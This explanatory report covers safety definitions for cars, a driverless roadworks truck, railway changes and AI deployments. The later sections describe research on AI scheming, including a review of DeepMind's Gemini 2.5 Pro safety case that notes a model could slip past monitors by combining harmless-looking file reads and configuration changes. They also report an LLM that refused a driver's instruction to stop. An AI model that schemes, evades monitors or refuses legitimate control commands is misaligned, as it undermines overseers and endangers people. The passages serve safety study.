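Šljivo and colleagues criticised ISO 26262 for lacking guidance on how to record and check assumptions systematically. They proposed safety contracts, in which the supplier guarantees a behaviour if certain assumptions hold. A strong contract covers conditions that apply to every use of the component, and a weak contract covers conditions specific to particular configurations. For the steering controller, the voltage range would belong in a strong contract. Two weak contracts could guarantee that the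 motor stops in 30 milliseconds with the normal fault check and in 20 with the faster one, so the carmaker would know which setting it needed.

They demonstrated the method on software that positions the lifting arms of two construction machines. The method should make comparisons easier when assumptions are precise, but they accepted that some parts of a contract would remain informal, such as whether a driver is attentive, which an engineer still has to judge.

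### Machine-learning components

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the automotive safety process to artificial intelligence. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a 2025 case study on estimating battery charge, the specification treats an AI system as an element with one or more AI components. Ordinary software in the same system, such as code that prepares the data, stays under ISO 26262. A safety element out of context (SEooC) is also an element, so a supplier could in principle develop a neural network as an SEooC.

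*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the inputs from which engineers derive AI safety requirements under ISO/PAS 8800. These inputs include the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, a definition of its input space (the range of data it has to handle), and weaknesses found in operation. Before it has a customer, the supplier has to assume the allocated requirements and at least part of the input space.

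The allocated requirements may be the harder part. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. The paper disputes this assumption for Level 3 systems. If it is right, a supplier would be assuming a target that the carmaker may be unable to derive.

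Checking the assumptions is also harder than for the steering controller. Suppose a supplier trains a pedestrian detector on images from cameras 1.3 metres above the road, and a carmaker wants to use it with a camera mounted at 2.2 metres on a van. Engineers can see that the assumption has failed, but they cannot work out from the two heights how many more pedestrians the detector will miss. They have to test it again with images from the van, and perhaps retrain it.

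*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that safety arguments built with AMLAS, a method for machine learning, are meaningful only with reference to the wider system and its operating context. A detector that keeps learning while the vehicle is in use may also soon differ from the one in the safety manual. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 covers the boundaries and interfaces of AI components but does not fully address such learning.

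A carmaker that uses a large language model may not get a safety manual at all. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines general-purpose models that carmakers adapt for vehicle control. Previously, a carmaker could require a supplier to follow an agreed process from data collection to testing. But a general-purpose model is not built for cars, and its developer gives the carmaker little access to its technical details.

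The researchers tested four models with Talk2Drive, an open-source program that turns a driver's spoken request into a command for the vehicle. They spoke 30 commands for highways, intersections and parking. Some models responded in under 0.1 seconds, but others took many seconds, which is far too long for steering. One model refused an instruction to stop. The test was meant to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they would happen on the road.

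Feakins and colleagues also drafted a safety argument about delayed steering but could not complete it, partly because it was unclear how a safety monitor would work. A carmaker can tell the model in plain text how to behave, but this doesn't provide a guaranteed response time to compare with what the car requires. The carmaker has to measure the delay itself, and measure it again whenever the developer changes the model.

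## Reviewing a definition and revising it after a change

A reviewer compares an item or system definition with the hazard analysis and looks for mismatches. A real example makes this easier, but companies seldom publish one. One exception is a driverless truck for motorway roadworks in Germany, whose developers released the whole hazard table. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) describes how the project team, which included the truck maker MAN and several suppliers, carried out the analysis under ISO 26262.

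The truck drives behind a maintenance vehicle and shields its crew from traffic. It has four operating modes:

- **Manual Mode:** a person drives the truck to and from the site, at up to 90 km/h.
- **Follow Mode:** the empty truck follows about 90 metres behind the leading vehicle on the hard shoulder, using sensors to detect that vehicle and the lane markings.
- **Coupled Mode:** it follows about 10 metres behind, to get past acceleration and deceleration lanes, relying mainly on motion data that the leading vehicle sends by radio.
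- **Safe Halt:** it stops and stands still. It also switches to this mode if it leaves the limits of its design.

In the automated modes the truck drives at 10 km/h, with a tolerance of 2 km/h. The item is only the control logic. The steering, brakes, drivetrain and sensors are separate elements that exchange signals with it.

A reviewer can check such a definition with four questions:

1. Does every function lead to an analysed hazard in each operating mode, or to a recorded reason why there is none?
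2. Does every interface have a named person or organisation responsible on each side?
3. Does every assumption have evidence?
4. Which operating situations are absent?

### Tracing functions to hazards

The reviewer can draw a grid of functions against operating modes and look for empty cells. The list of functions needs checking first. The project team wrote its item definition in prose, with some tables and figures, and picked out the functions by hand. This took several rounds because the team had overlooked some functions and defined others in contradictory ways. Stolte and colleagues recommend semi-formal or formal notation for systems with more functions.

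The same malfunction can be harmless in one mode and dangerous in another. If the display shows the wrong mode while a trained worker is driving, the worker is briefly confused. If it does so in Follow Mode, the crew ahead may believe the truck is parked and drive on past an acceleration lane. The truck then follows them into a place where Follow Mode does not work, and may drift into traffic. The team rated this ASIL A.

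The published table has no row for a wrong display in Coupled Mode. Gaps in the row numbers show that the team discarded some rows, so it may have considered this case and found no hazard. A reviewer should still ask why the row is missing and have the team add the reason to the table.

Comparing similar rows is also useful. In most rows where a car hits the drifting truck, the team chose severity S3 and controllability C1, but in the row for the wrong display it chose S2 for what seems to be the same collision. For a truck that hits the protective vehicle, the team usually chose C2, but in the wrong-display row it chose C1 with the same explanation. With the usual classes, both sums would be 8 and the rating would be ASIL B. There may be a good reason for the difference, but the table does not include one.

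### Tracing interfaces and assumptions

For interfaces, the reviewer asks what could cross the boundary in every mode, including those in which the item should do nothing. The protective truck's control logic needs access to the brakes so that it can stop from 10 km/h. Because of the planned brake design, a malfunction could also brake the truck at full force while a person drives it on a motorway. If the anti-lock function fails too, the wheels lock and the driver cannot steer. The team rated this ASIL D, so the brake supplier received strict requirements even though the item is meant for work at walking or jogging speed.

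Reviewers of a railway system definition can also apply the European Union Agency for Railways' advice that everyone affected by a change should agree who will fulfil each safety requirement, and that nobody should receive a requirement beyond their responsibility and control. At the level crossing, a maintenance contractor can accept responsibility for cleaning the radar but not for traffic queues. If the road authority has not agreed to manage the queues, the reviewer has found an interface for which nobody is responsible.

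The more effect an assumption has, the more evidence it needs. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018) requires engineers to validate what the item definition assumes about external measures, meaning anything outside the item that reduces the harm from a malfunction, such as stability control, run-flat tyres or crash barriers. Engineers also must not count a measure twice. If they lower a hazard's ASIL because a barrier separates opposing traffic, they cannot then use the same barrier as a safety measure in the functional safety concept.

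The team investigated some of the exposure figures for the protective truck, such as how often vehicles make emergency stops on the hard shoulder, but relied on expert judgement alone for the severity and controllability classes. Replacing every judgement with data could take months, so it helps to find out first which ones could change a rating.

For example, the operating instructions forbid workers to start automated driving without a leading vehicle, and the team relied on this rule when it chose exposure E0. The other classes for a collision with a truck are S2 and C2, so the sum reaches 7, the threshold for ASIL A, only at E3. Workers would have to break the rule for more than about 1% of the operating time to reach E3. The reviewer therefore needs evidence only that violations are rare, which training records and logs could provide.

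The Cambrian line incident shows the value of tracing an assumption to a requirement. A reviewer who started from the signallers' check and looked for a requirement that their screen be independent of the reloading software would have found none, which would have been a reason to stop the project.

### Looking for absent situations

The hardest part of reviewing a definition is finding what it leaves out. The truck's hazard table includes a case where the truck fails to stop while a person is standing between it and a stopped car. Because a person can step aside from a vehicle moving at 10 km/h, the team chose S2, E2 and C1, which add up to 5 and give QM.

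The table has no row for someone lying injured beside the car or kneeling to change a wheel. That person might be unable to move in time, and C3 would raise the sum to 7 and the rating to ASIL A. If such cases are rare enough for E1, the rating returns to QM. The team may have been right about obstacle detection, but its rating depends on these cases, and a reviewer would want to see them in the table.

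Experts can help find such cases by challenging each row. Stolte and colleagues recount Rolf Johansson's suggestion that a list is probably complete once experts can add no scenario that leads to a new safety goal. The truck's developers also looked for scenarios that would raise the ASIL of an existing goal, which is useful because the injured person would not lead to a new one.

Another way is to generate the situations, which Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2016) tried on the same truck in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*. They turned the item definition into a graph of skills, such as "perceive objects" and "plan trajectory", with arrows showing which skills depend on others. They then applied guide words to the skills to find malfunctions, and combined these with descriptions of the truck's speed and surroundings: the road on either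 side, its width and curvature, the traffic, the weather and objects on the hard shoulder.

A database generated every combination and removed those that were impossible or irrelevant. Experts judged the rest:

| Operating mode | Combinations | Left after filtering | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Mode | 5,328 | 373 | 238 |
| Safe Halt | 5,328 | 344 | 105 |
| Follow Mode | 5,328 | 377 | 170 |
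| Coupled Mode | 5,328 | 368 | 237 |

The experts had to assess 1,462 combinations for a truck that drives at 10 km/h on one kind of road. Many led to the same hazard with the same rating. Bagschik and colleagues kept the number down by describing the surroundings coarsely, for example by classing weather only as valid or invalid. This avoids splitting situations so finely that their exposure classes drop, but "invalid weather" covers fog, ice and low sun, which affect the truck in different ways.

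The filter also removed 3,744 combinations that had more than one malfunction or breach of the truck's limits, as engineers working to ISO 26262 normally consider single faults. But fog alone can breach the truck's limits and blind its sensors at the same time. The database still contained combinations with fog and no sensor fault, and the experts could have considered the sensors there if they had thought of it. Bagschik and colleagues said that they could not prove their list was complete and knew of no way to measure completeness.

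### Who reviews what

In the car industry, ISO calls the checks on functional safety "confirmation measures". They include confirmation reviews of particular documents, an audit of the process, and an assessment of the functional safety that the item achieves. According to the trade website 42how, the assessors consider the results of the reviews and audits. Reviewers need a degree of independence from the people whose work they judge.

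A safety manager should plan a separate review of the item definition rather than rely on the hazard analysis review to cover it. A reviewer who checks whether the hazard analysis agrees with the definition can approve both even if both omit the same function. The reviewer of the definition needs other sources, such as the vehicle's wiring diagram, the list of software features that marketing has promised, and complaints about earlier models.

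For railways, CSM-RA requires the proposer of a significant change to appoint an independent assessment body. This body judges whether the proposer's risk management is consistent overall and whether the change fits safely into the railway. According to the European Union Agency for Railways, the body must examine the interfaces in depth, including whether the proposer has found every risk that crosses them and named the party that controls each risk. It also assesses whether staff can use and maintain the system safely in normal and degraded operation.

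The agency calls an exhaustive system definition the most critical part of the preparation for a risk assessment. The assessment body has to judge whether the definition is complete without having written it. It can compare it with the list in CSM-RA, but only people who know the line will notice if the definition leaves out, for example, a farm track that crosses the line 200 metres beyond the station.

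### Leaving the limits

An item definition includes limits, and a conventional hazard analysis covers what goes wrong within them. Bagschik and colleagues also included conditions outside a truck's limits, reasoning that a vehicle can cause an accident there even if no part of it has failed.

Several rows in the later hazard table concern the same problem:

| How the truck leaves its limits | Rating | Main reason |
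|---|---|---|
| It drives faster than 12 km/h | ASIL B | The steering may oscillate and take it into traffic |
| It should switch to Safe Halt but does not | ASIL B | It keeps driving in conditions that do not suit it |
| The crew sees the wrong mode on the display and leads it past an acceleration lane | ASIL A | It enters a stretch of road where Follow Mode does not work |
| It follows the wrong vehicle | QM | Other vehicles rarely drive slowly along the hard shoulder |
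| It drives without a leading vehicle | QM | The operating instructions prohibit this |

The engineers designed the truck's steering control for speeds up to 12 km/h, so they cannot predict how it will behave above that speed, even though a truck at 15 km/h is not much more dangerous in itself than one at 12 km/h. A limit in a definition therefore marks where the team's knowledge ends, and the truck needs a way to detect when it exceeds that limit.

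Safe Halt, the response to leaving the limits, also needs its own analysis. It brakes the truck at 4 metres per second squared, which is harmless at 10 km/h on the hard shoulder, but the team rated the same braking ASIL B if it happens by mistake while a person is driving in a convoy. The truck also does not actively sense its surroundings in Safe Halt, so if it starts to roll on a slope, it can enter the right-hand lane without detecting the traffic there.

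### The objection that safety means too little

Some critics think the problems begin with the standards' vocabulary. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace how ISO 26262's definitions connect. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, risk concerns harm to people, and the hazards that lead to harm come from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or a departure from the design intent. Engineers who follow these definitions implicitly assume that a system is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. They also tend to assess hazards one at a time and treat the vehicle as safe once production starts.

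Koopman and Widen argue that human drivers have made this workable. A driver who meets a flooded road or a police officer directing traffic deals with it, whether or not an engineer thought of it. Without a driver, the vehicle has to do four things that the definitions mostly leave out:

- cope with objects and events that nobody included in its training or testing
- recognise when it has gone beyond its operating limits and respond acceptably
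- fit in with other road users and emergency services, whom its designers do not control
- obey legal and ethical constraints, even where breaking them might reduce the total number of crashes

Unforeseen events are a problem partly because there are so many kinds. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare event, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million kilometres. Together, they occur about once every 10,000 kilometres, so a company that tests for a million kilometres will meet about 100 of them. Even if it corrects the car's behaviour in every one, about 99% of the kinds remain untested. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, includes a search for unknown scenarios, but Koopman and Widen object that it is still based on the assumption that a company can achieve acceptable safety before release.

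Robotaxis can cause harm without crashing. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Some involved cars that had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely. No one showed conclusively that these incidents hurt anyone. An engineer who looks only for crashes would count such a stop as a success, although it can delay an ambulance.

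In another of Koopman and Widen's examples, a robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. Koopman and Widen relied on press reports, which do not establish what the company had specified. The case still shows that pulling over can be dangerous, so a definition that includes it as a safe response should also include what information the car needs before pulling over.

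Koopman and Widen propose that a vehicle is acceptably safe when it meets a set of safety constraints, one of which is a limit on risk. Another might require the vehicle to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, whatever chance of a collision the vehicle's software calculates. They extend "loss" to include negative effects on society, and "risk" to include patterns of losses. If automation halved road deaths but doubled the number of pedestrians killed, the pattern would matter as well as the total. They also no longer restrict the safety case to a defined environment, as is usual, because the vehicle may end up outside that environment.

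This last proposal is the most relevant to anyone writing a definition. The document would still state the limits, but it would also have to cover what the vehicle does beyond them and who else is affected.

The protective truck's developers worked to ISO 26262 and still analysed what happens outside the limits, which suggests that engineers can extend the existing method. But their table records no hazard when the truck stops without warning on the hard shoulder, because its warning lights are on and no traffic should be there. The stopped truck could still block the way for an ambulance or a car that has broken down. Staffed protective vehicles block the hard shoulder too, but the driver can move out of the way at once.

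Koopman and Widen doubt that engineers could simply interpret the old terms more broadly, because a company that mainly wants to comply has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation. They accept that ISO 26262 may keep narrower terms, as long as these do not prevent a team from using the broader ones. That seems a sensible compromise, since a carmaker can define a conventional power steering system well without considering the fire service.

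### Refining the definition and the hazard analysis in turn

In 2016, before this objection was raised, Fredrik Warg and colleagues described an iterative method for automated driving that partly addresses these difficulties. As Stolte and colleagues summarise it, the team starts with a preliminary description of the feature, analyses its hazards, refines the function, and reaches an item definition only through this process. In practice, a team often learns from the hazard analysis that it has defined the wrong item, although ISO 26262 presents the concept phase as a sequence.

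The truck's developers started from a more advanced definition and used two loops. In the first, they changed what the truck does. They had wanted it to drive around obstacles by moving into the right-hand lane of the motorway. This proved too difficult for the project's budget, so they limited the truck to the hard shoulder and the acceleration and deceleration lanes. Their hazard analysis no longer had to cover a driverless truck that deliberately enters traffic.

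In the second loop, they kept the functions and described the hazards more precisely. An early safety goal was that the truck must not cross the edge of the hard shoulder. It was rated ASIL D, and this applied to the sensors, the control logic and the steering. The team then separated two cases:

| Steering fault | How the truck moves | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Within the steering limit in the definition | It drifts sideways at about 0.4 metres per second, so other drivers have time to react | ASIL B |
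| Beyond the limit, up to full lock | It swerves across the motorway | ASIL D |

At 0.4 metres per second, the truck takes 2.5 seconds to move one metre into the lane. If the steering cannot exceed its limit, a sensor or logic error causes only this slow drift. The team therefore added an ASIL D goal to enforce the steering limit and lowered the original goal to ASIL B. A reliable limit on steering angle is probably much easier to build than a camera system that never misreads a lane marking.

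This refinement is legitimate because something enforces the limit. A team under pressure could also lower the ratings by narrowing the definition on paper, for instance by stating that the vehicle operates only in good visibility, without building anything that detects fog. When a rating has dropped between two versions, a reviewer should ask what now prevents the more dangerous case. For the truck, that is a safety goal with the highest rating.

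Iteration also takes effort, and the truck's developers found it hard to keep the definition and the hazard analysis consistent even for such a limited vehicle. Before the project, its experts had underestimated the work needed for the control logic and the display. Refining a definition before release also does not deal with rare events that appear only afterwards. Koopman and Widen point to UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, which requires companies to monitor safety indicators and use feedback from the road to correct problems.

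### Impact analysis for cars

Once a system is in use, its definition can become wrong because someone changes the system or because its surroundings change. ISO 26262 covers both cases through an impact analysis, which the 2018 edition places in Part 2. Engineers decide whether they have a new item, a modified item, or an existing item in a modified environment. If anything has changed, they analyse the implications for functional safety. They also analyse the impact of reusing a single element, to find out whether it can meet its safety requirements in the new context.

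The first edition has more detail on what to look at. ISO distinguishes design modifications, such as a new feature, from implementation modifications, such as a software correction that does not change the specification. Changes to configuration or calibration data also count if they affect how the item behaves. On the protective truck, the maximum steering angle might be a single number in a file. A technician who increased it to help the truck through tight bends would remove the basis for the ASIL B rating.

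An item's environment changes when a carmaker installs it in another vehicle variant or upgrades a neighbouring item. Adding lane centering to a car, for example, changes the environment of its power steering even if the steering supplier changes nothing.

In the impact analysis, engineers compare the old and new conditions in four areas:

- operating situations and modes
- interfaces with the environment
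- installation, including the item's location and the vehicle variant
- environmental conditions, such as temperature, altitude, vibration and electromagnetic interference

They then identify the affected documents, rework them and adjust the safety plan. If an old product lacks some documents that ISO 26262 requires, they also have to work out how to fill the gaps.

Suppose a road authority opens the hard shoulder to ordinary traffic at busy times, as happens on some motorways. The protective truck is unchanged, but its hazard table assigns class E2 to obstacles in its path, and vehicles ahead of it would be normal on an open hard shoulder. With E4, even the case of a standing person who can step aside has a sum of 7 and is rated ASIL A. Passing traffic would add worse situations, since cars might approach the truck from behind in the same lane at 100 km/h. The obvious remedy is to use the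 truck only when the hard shoulder is closed, and the revised definition then has to record who checks this and how.

The reviewer can repeat the four questions for each changed entry and for whatever interacts with it. Keeping the old numbering, as the truck's developers did, helps a reader follow a hazard from one version of the table to the next.

### Significant changes to a railway

The CSM-RA regulation sorts changes differently. If a change has no effect on safety, the proposer does not need the risk management process in the regulation. If it does have an effect, Article 4 requires the proposer to decide by expert judgement whether the change is significant, using six criteria. Suppose a railway wants to replace the radar at its level crossing with a camera system:

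| Criterion | Question for the new camera |
|---|---|
| Consequence of failure | What is the worst credible result if the camera misses a car, given the safeguards outside the system? |
| Novelty | Is the technology new to railways, or new to this organisation? |
| Complexity | How many other parts and tasks does the change affect? |
| Monitoring | Can the railway observe the camera's performance throughout its life and intervene? |
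| Reversibility | Can the railway go back to the radar? |
| Additionality | Which recent safety-related changes to the crossing did the railway consider not significant? |

There is no score or threshold, so two railways could reach different conclusions about the same camera. The proposer has to keep documents that justify the decision.

Additionality matters because small changes accumulate. Suppose trains trigger the crossing's warning from 2,000 metres away, which gives 60 seconds of warning at 120 km/h. If the railway raises the line speed in four steps of 10 km/h and leaves the detection point where it is, each step removes only three to five seconds. At 160 km/h, the warning lasts 45 seconds. A railway that compared each step only with the one before might never notice that it had lost a quarter of the warning time.

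### Safe integration of every change

A proposer who decides that a change is not significant does not have to appoint an independent assessment body. According to the European Union Agency for Railways' note on safe integration, the proposer must still assess the risks and show that the change fits safely into the railway. However, only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the regulation.

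The agency wrote the note because railway companies understood safe integration in different ways, which made it harder for one country to accept another's results. Many took it to mean technical compatibility, for instance that a train fits the track and exchanges the right signals with it. For the agency, the proposer also has to show that:

- the new element is safe in itself and does what it should
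- the assessment covers the effects on the people who operate and maintain it, where these matter
- the element does not make the resulting system unacceptably unsafe in its real surroundings

A new camera could pass every compatibility test at the crossing and still make the railway less safe. If it reports an obstacle whenever a plastic bag blows across the road, trains will often stop, signallers will get used to overriding it, and one day they may override a correct warning. The supplier is unlikely to find this problem by analysing the camera. The agency warns that careful assessments of the parts cannot always make up for a missing assessment of the whole railway, and it makes the infrastructure manager and the train operators jointly responsible for assessing the whole.

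The proposer also has to consider the parts of the railway that stay the same and the period before the change is complete. If a railway replaces the radars at 50 crossings over two years, technicians will maintain two kinds of equipment during that time and may apply the wrong procedure to one of them. Neither the old definition nor the new one covers this mix of equipment. The agency notes that such temporary risks can last for months or years and usually differ from those of the finished system, so each stage of the migration needs its own description and safety measures.

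Who starts the change can also matter. A regional authority may buy a fleet of trains without consulting the company that will run them or the one that manages the track. Those companies then receive finished trains, along with rules for safe use that better design could have made unnecessary. The agency advises involving both companies from the tender stage, while the authority can still change the definition cheaply.

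## What AI law and safety-case research ask developers to describe

No standard requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to write an item definition or a system definition. Such a model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. But EU law requires developers to record some of the same information, and voluntary guides cover more of it. Researchers who write safety cases for AI are also supposed to start by describing what they are assessing.

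### The AI Act and intended purpose

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires developers to keep technical documentation on each general-purpose model and to give it to regulators on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is intended to perform, and the types of AI system that others can build with it
- the acceptable use policy, release date, methods of distribution and licence
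- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the formats of inputs and outputs
- the technical means, such as tools and infrastructure, that others need to integrate the model
- the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- the training data, computing resources and energy consumption

If the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training computation, the developer must also describe its evaluations and their results, any adversarial testing and, where applicable, how the software components fit together.

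Most of this concerns how the developer made the model. A developer could satisfy the first entry by writing "writes and edits text and code; suitable for chat assistants and coding tools". An engineer looking for hazards could not tell from that description whether the model can delete files, who checks its work or what happens when it fails.

The Act's term "intended purpose" is much closer to an item definition. It means the use for which a provider intends an AI system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". But the term applies to systems, and the Act treats a model as one component of a system. If a company uses a general-purpose model to build a tool for ranking job applicants, the company has to state the tool's intended purpose and consider foreseeable misuse, while the model's developer only has to describe the model's tasks in general terms.

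This resembles the split between a carmaker and the supplier of an SEooC, except that the Act does not require a safety manual for the model. Under Annex XII, a model developer gives its customers information such as the maximum length of the model's inputs and how the model can interact with outside hardware and software. This helps them connect the model, but they still do not know under which conditions it is safe.

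### The model report

Developers of models with systemic risk can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter send a model report to the EU's AI Office. The report has to describe:

- the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities (such as a tendency to deceive) and affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do
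- how people have used the model and are expected to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models
- the versions that the company offers or uses, and how their safeguards and risks differ
- how the company intends the model to behave, including its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's request

This is closer to an engineering definition than Annex XI is. The second entry matters because a company may use one model to write the software that monitors the next model. The third entry prevents a company from describing a well-protected version of a model and selling a less protected one under the same name.

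The company must also state why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. It must update the report if, for instance, the model gains new tools or people start to use it in materially different ways. It should evaluate the model with software and tools similar to those the model will have in use. But the code does not require the company to draw a boundary or name who is responsible on each side of an interface.

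Companies also have to decide which deployments their documents cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both the AI Act and a Californian law on frontier models. Its risk assessments apply to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They apply to internal deployments only in some cases, for risks that result from a model circumventing oversight. An ordinary mistake by a model used by OpenAI's own engineers seems to fall outside this scope, although it could damage systems that customers depend on.

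### Two voluntary guides

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in 2023. Of its four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), Map is the closest to a system definition. An organisation that follows Map documents the system's intended purposes, settings of use, types of users and their expectations, relevant laws, and assumptions and limits. It then specifies the system's tasks, the limits of its knowledge, its scope of application, the skills operators need and how humans will oversee it. It also maps the risks of third-party software and data.

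NIST expects the results of Map to support an initial decision on whether to proceed with the system. Map comes before measurement, as the item definition comes before the hazard analysis. But Map covers social effects and business value as well as safety, and a team could complete it in prose without listing what crosses the system's boundary.

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is a guide to assessing how an AI system affects people and society. Assessors describe the system's capabilities, purpose, and intended and unintended uses, along with its data, algorithms and models. They also describe where people will use it, in which languages, and how complex and constrained that environment is. Unintended uses are a useful addition to the car and railway lists, because people can find new uses for a general-purpose model without changing it.

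Both guides work best for a specific system. A team describing the tool that ranks job applicants could name the country, the languages, the recruiters and the people affected. The developer of the underlying model would have to cover every product that anyone builds with it, and would probably use general categories.

### Safety cases for a deployment

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) brought the safety case into the discussion of advanced AI. In its method, a developer first defines the deployment decision and the macrosystem, which includes the model and everything around it that affects safety, such as human oversight. The developer then specifies unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the deployment, divides the macrosystem into subsystems, and assesses the risk of each subsystem and of all of them together.

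The order is the same as in ISO 26262 and EN 50126. The decision always concerns a particular setting for a limited time, so the object of assessment is the deployment. The same model may be acceptable as a chat assistant but not as an agent with access to a company's servers.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this literature starts the safety case too late. Engineers in other industries develop a safety case from the start of the design until the system goes out of service. Researchers on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, tend to test a finished model and cite the absence of dangerous behaviour as evidence that it is safe. Aircraft engineers test engines too, for instance against bird strikes, but an engine is safe mainly because of earlier design decisions. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer could adapt their method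 to decisions about continuing training, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this still separates stages of a model's life that affect one another.

The objection is a fair description of safety engineering. EN 50126 places system definition in the second of twelve phases, when the definition is still easy to change. A developer who first describes the deployment after training can still restrict the model's tools, but can no longer change the data it was trained on.

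### DeepMind's safety case without a system model

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it was as good at acting unnoticed as the most skilled people and had at least a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

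Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people spent about one day a week on it for three months. They had expected a system model, a description of the assured system and its surroundings that supports reasoning about safety, but the published case had none.

Its main claim was that a "model X", even if misaligned, would be unable to do severe harm in a "deployment Y". The reviewers could not tell whether X was only the language model or also included its memory, tools, guardrails and scaffold (the software that feeds prompts to a model and carries out the actions it chooses). They also could not tell how many copies would run, how much the model could do without a person, or what would happen when DeepMind updated it.

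Y was no clearer. DeepMind described it as internal deployment, and the reviewers inferred from DeepMind's concerns about sabotage that employees might use the model for AI research and safety work. But the reviewers did not know which teams would use it or who would oversee it. "Internal" could have meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Search and Google Cloud.

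The wording of the definition affects the risk rating, as it does for a car. The reviewers used ASIL's three classes (severity, exposure and controllability) to judge how rigorous the safety case needed to be. They rated severity high because the case concerned severe harm, and controllability uncertain because a scheming model might get around oversight. Exposure depended on what "internal deployment" meant, and would be high if the model worked on products across Google. They concluded that the case probably needed a high level of rigour, although DeepMind had barely described the deployment.

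They also had to define severe harm themselves, because DeepMind had left the threshold to society. They defined it as a loss of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Without a number, readers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree on whether the claim was true.

To continue, the reviewers built their own model of a typical internal deployment, with eleven components:

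| Group | Components |
|---|---|
| People | The person who sets the task; the person who reviews or stops the work |
| Orchestration | Scaffold; assembly of prompts and context; memory |
| Model | The language model itself |
| Controls | Access rules; safety monitors; logging; response to incidents |
| Actions | The gateway through which the model runs code and uses other tools |

DeepMind's evaluations had tested only the language model, but the other components can supply abilities that the model lacks. A model that knows little about its situation in a short test may learn much more from its instructions, retrieved documents and the memory of earlier sessions. It may also combine file reads and configuration changes that each look harmless, without triggering a monitor. The reviewers showed that tests of the model alone could not rule this out for the whole system, much as tests of a steering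 motor cannot show that a car will stay in its lane. They did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could do it.

The case also made an assumption about the environment, namely that oversight at least as good as that for human employees would stop anyone but a highly skilled saboteur. The reviewers challenged this with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a coding error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost more than $460 million. In both cases, an ordinary change made with privileged access got past ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything. These examples seriously weaken the assumption, though both were mistakes, and DeepMind may have meant it to cover only harm from scheming.

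DeepMind's paper may not have been meant to support a real deployment, and the reviewers found the evidence on this ambiguous. Google cited the paper in the model's public documentation but described the approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. The reviewers still applied the standard for a deployment decision, but noted that DeepMind had been unusually open about its argument and that the gaps were typical of the field.

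DeepMind explained the intent of its main claim before the project began and had an opportunity to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers would have preferred several rounds. With closer contact, they said, one option would have been to reject the case early and ask for the missing system model before spending more time on it. They now recommend that a developer supply:

- a system definition that covers the model, scaffold, tools and operating environment
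- the teams that will use the system, their tasks and the permitted level of autonomy
- its access to tools and networks, and any assumed isolation from other systems
- the people and procedures that oversee it
- the conditions under which the safety case stops being valid

DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors within about four months, but did not tie this to anything measurable. The safety case depended on the model being poor at planning and awareness of context, abilities that developers keep improving because they make a model more useful.

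### A customer draws its own boundary

A customer who buys a model has a different problem from its developer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the customer's problem using a fictional company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people, in car factories for example, and wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots.

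The study mainly examines whether the person who approves a deployment understands it. That person has to understand the safety argument, the decision, why this is the right decision to be considering, and the "system-in-context". The system-in-context is close to a system definition. It covers what lies inside the boundary, what belongs to the environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change while the safety claim still applies.

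| Inside RobotCorp's boundary | In the environment |
|---|---|
| The agent as RobotCorp has configured it, with its scaffold and permissions | The base Gemini 2.5 agent as supplied |
| Checks on the code it writes | The internet and the wider network |
| Physical safeguards on the robots | RobotCorp's corporate functions |
| Monitoring for attacks on other company systems | Laws, regulators and the person who makes the decision |

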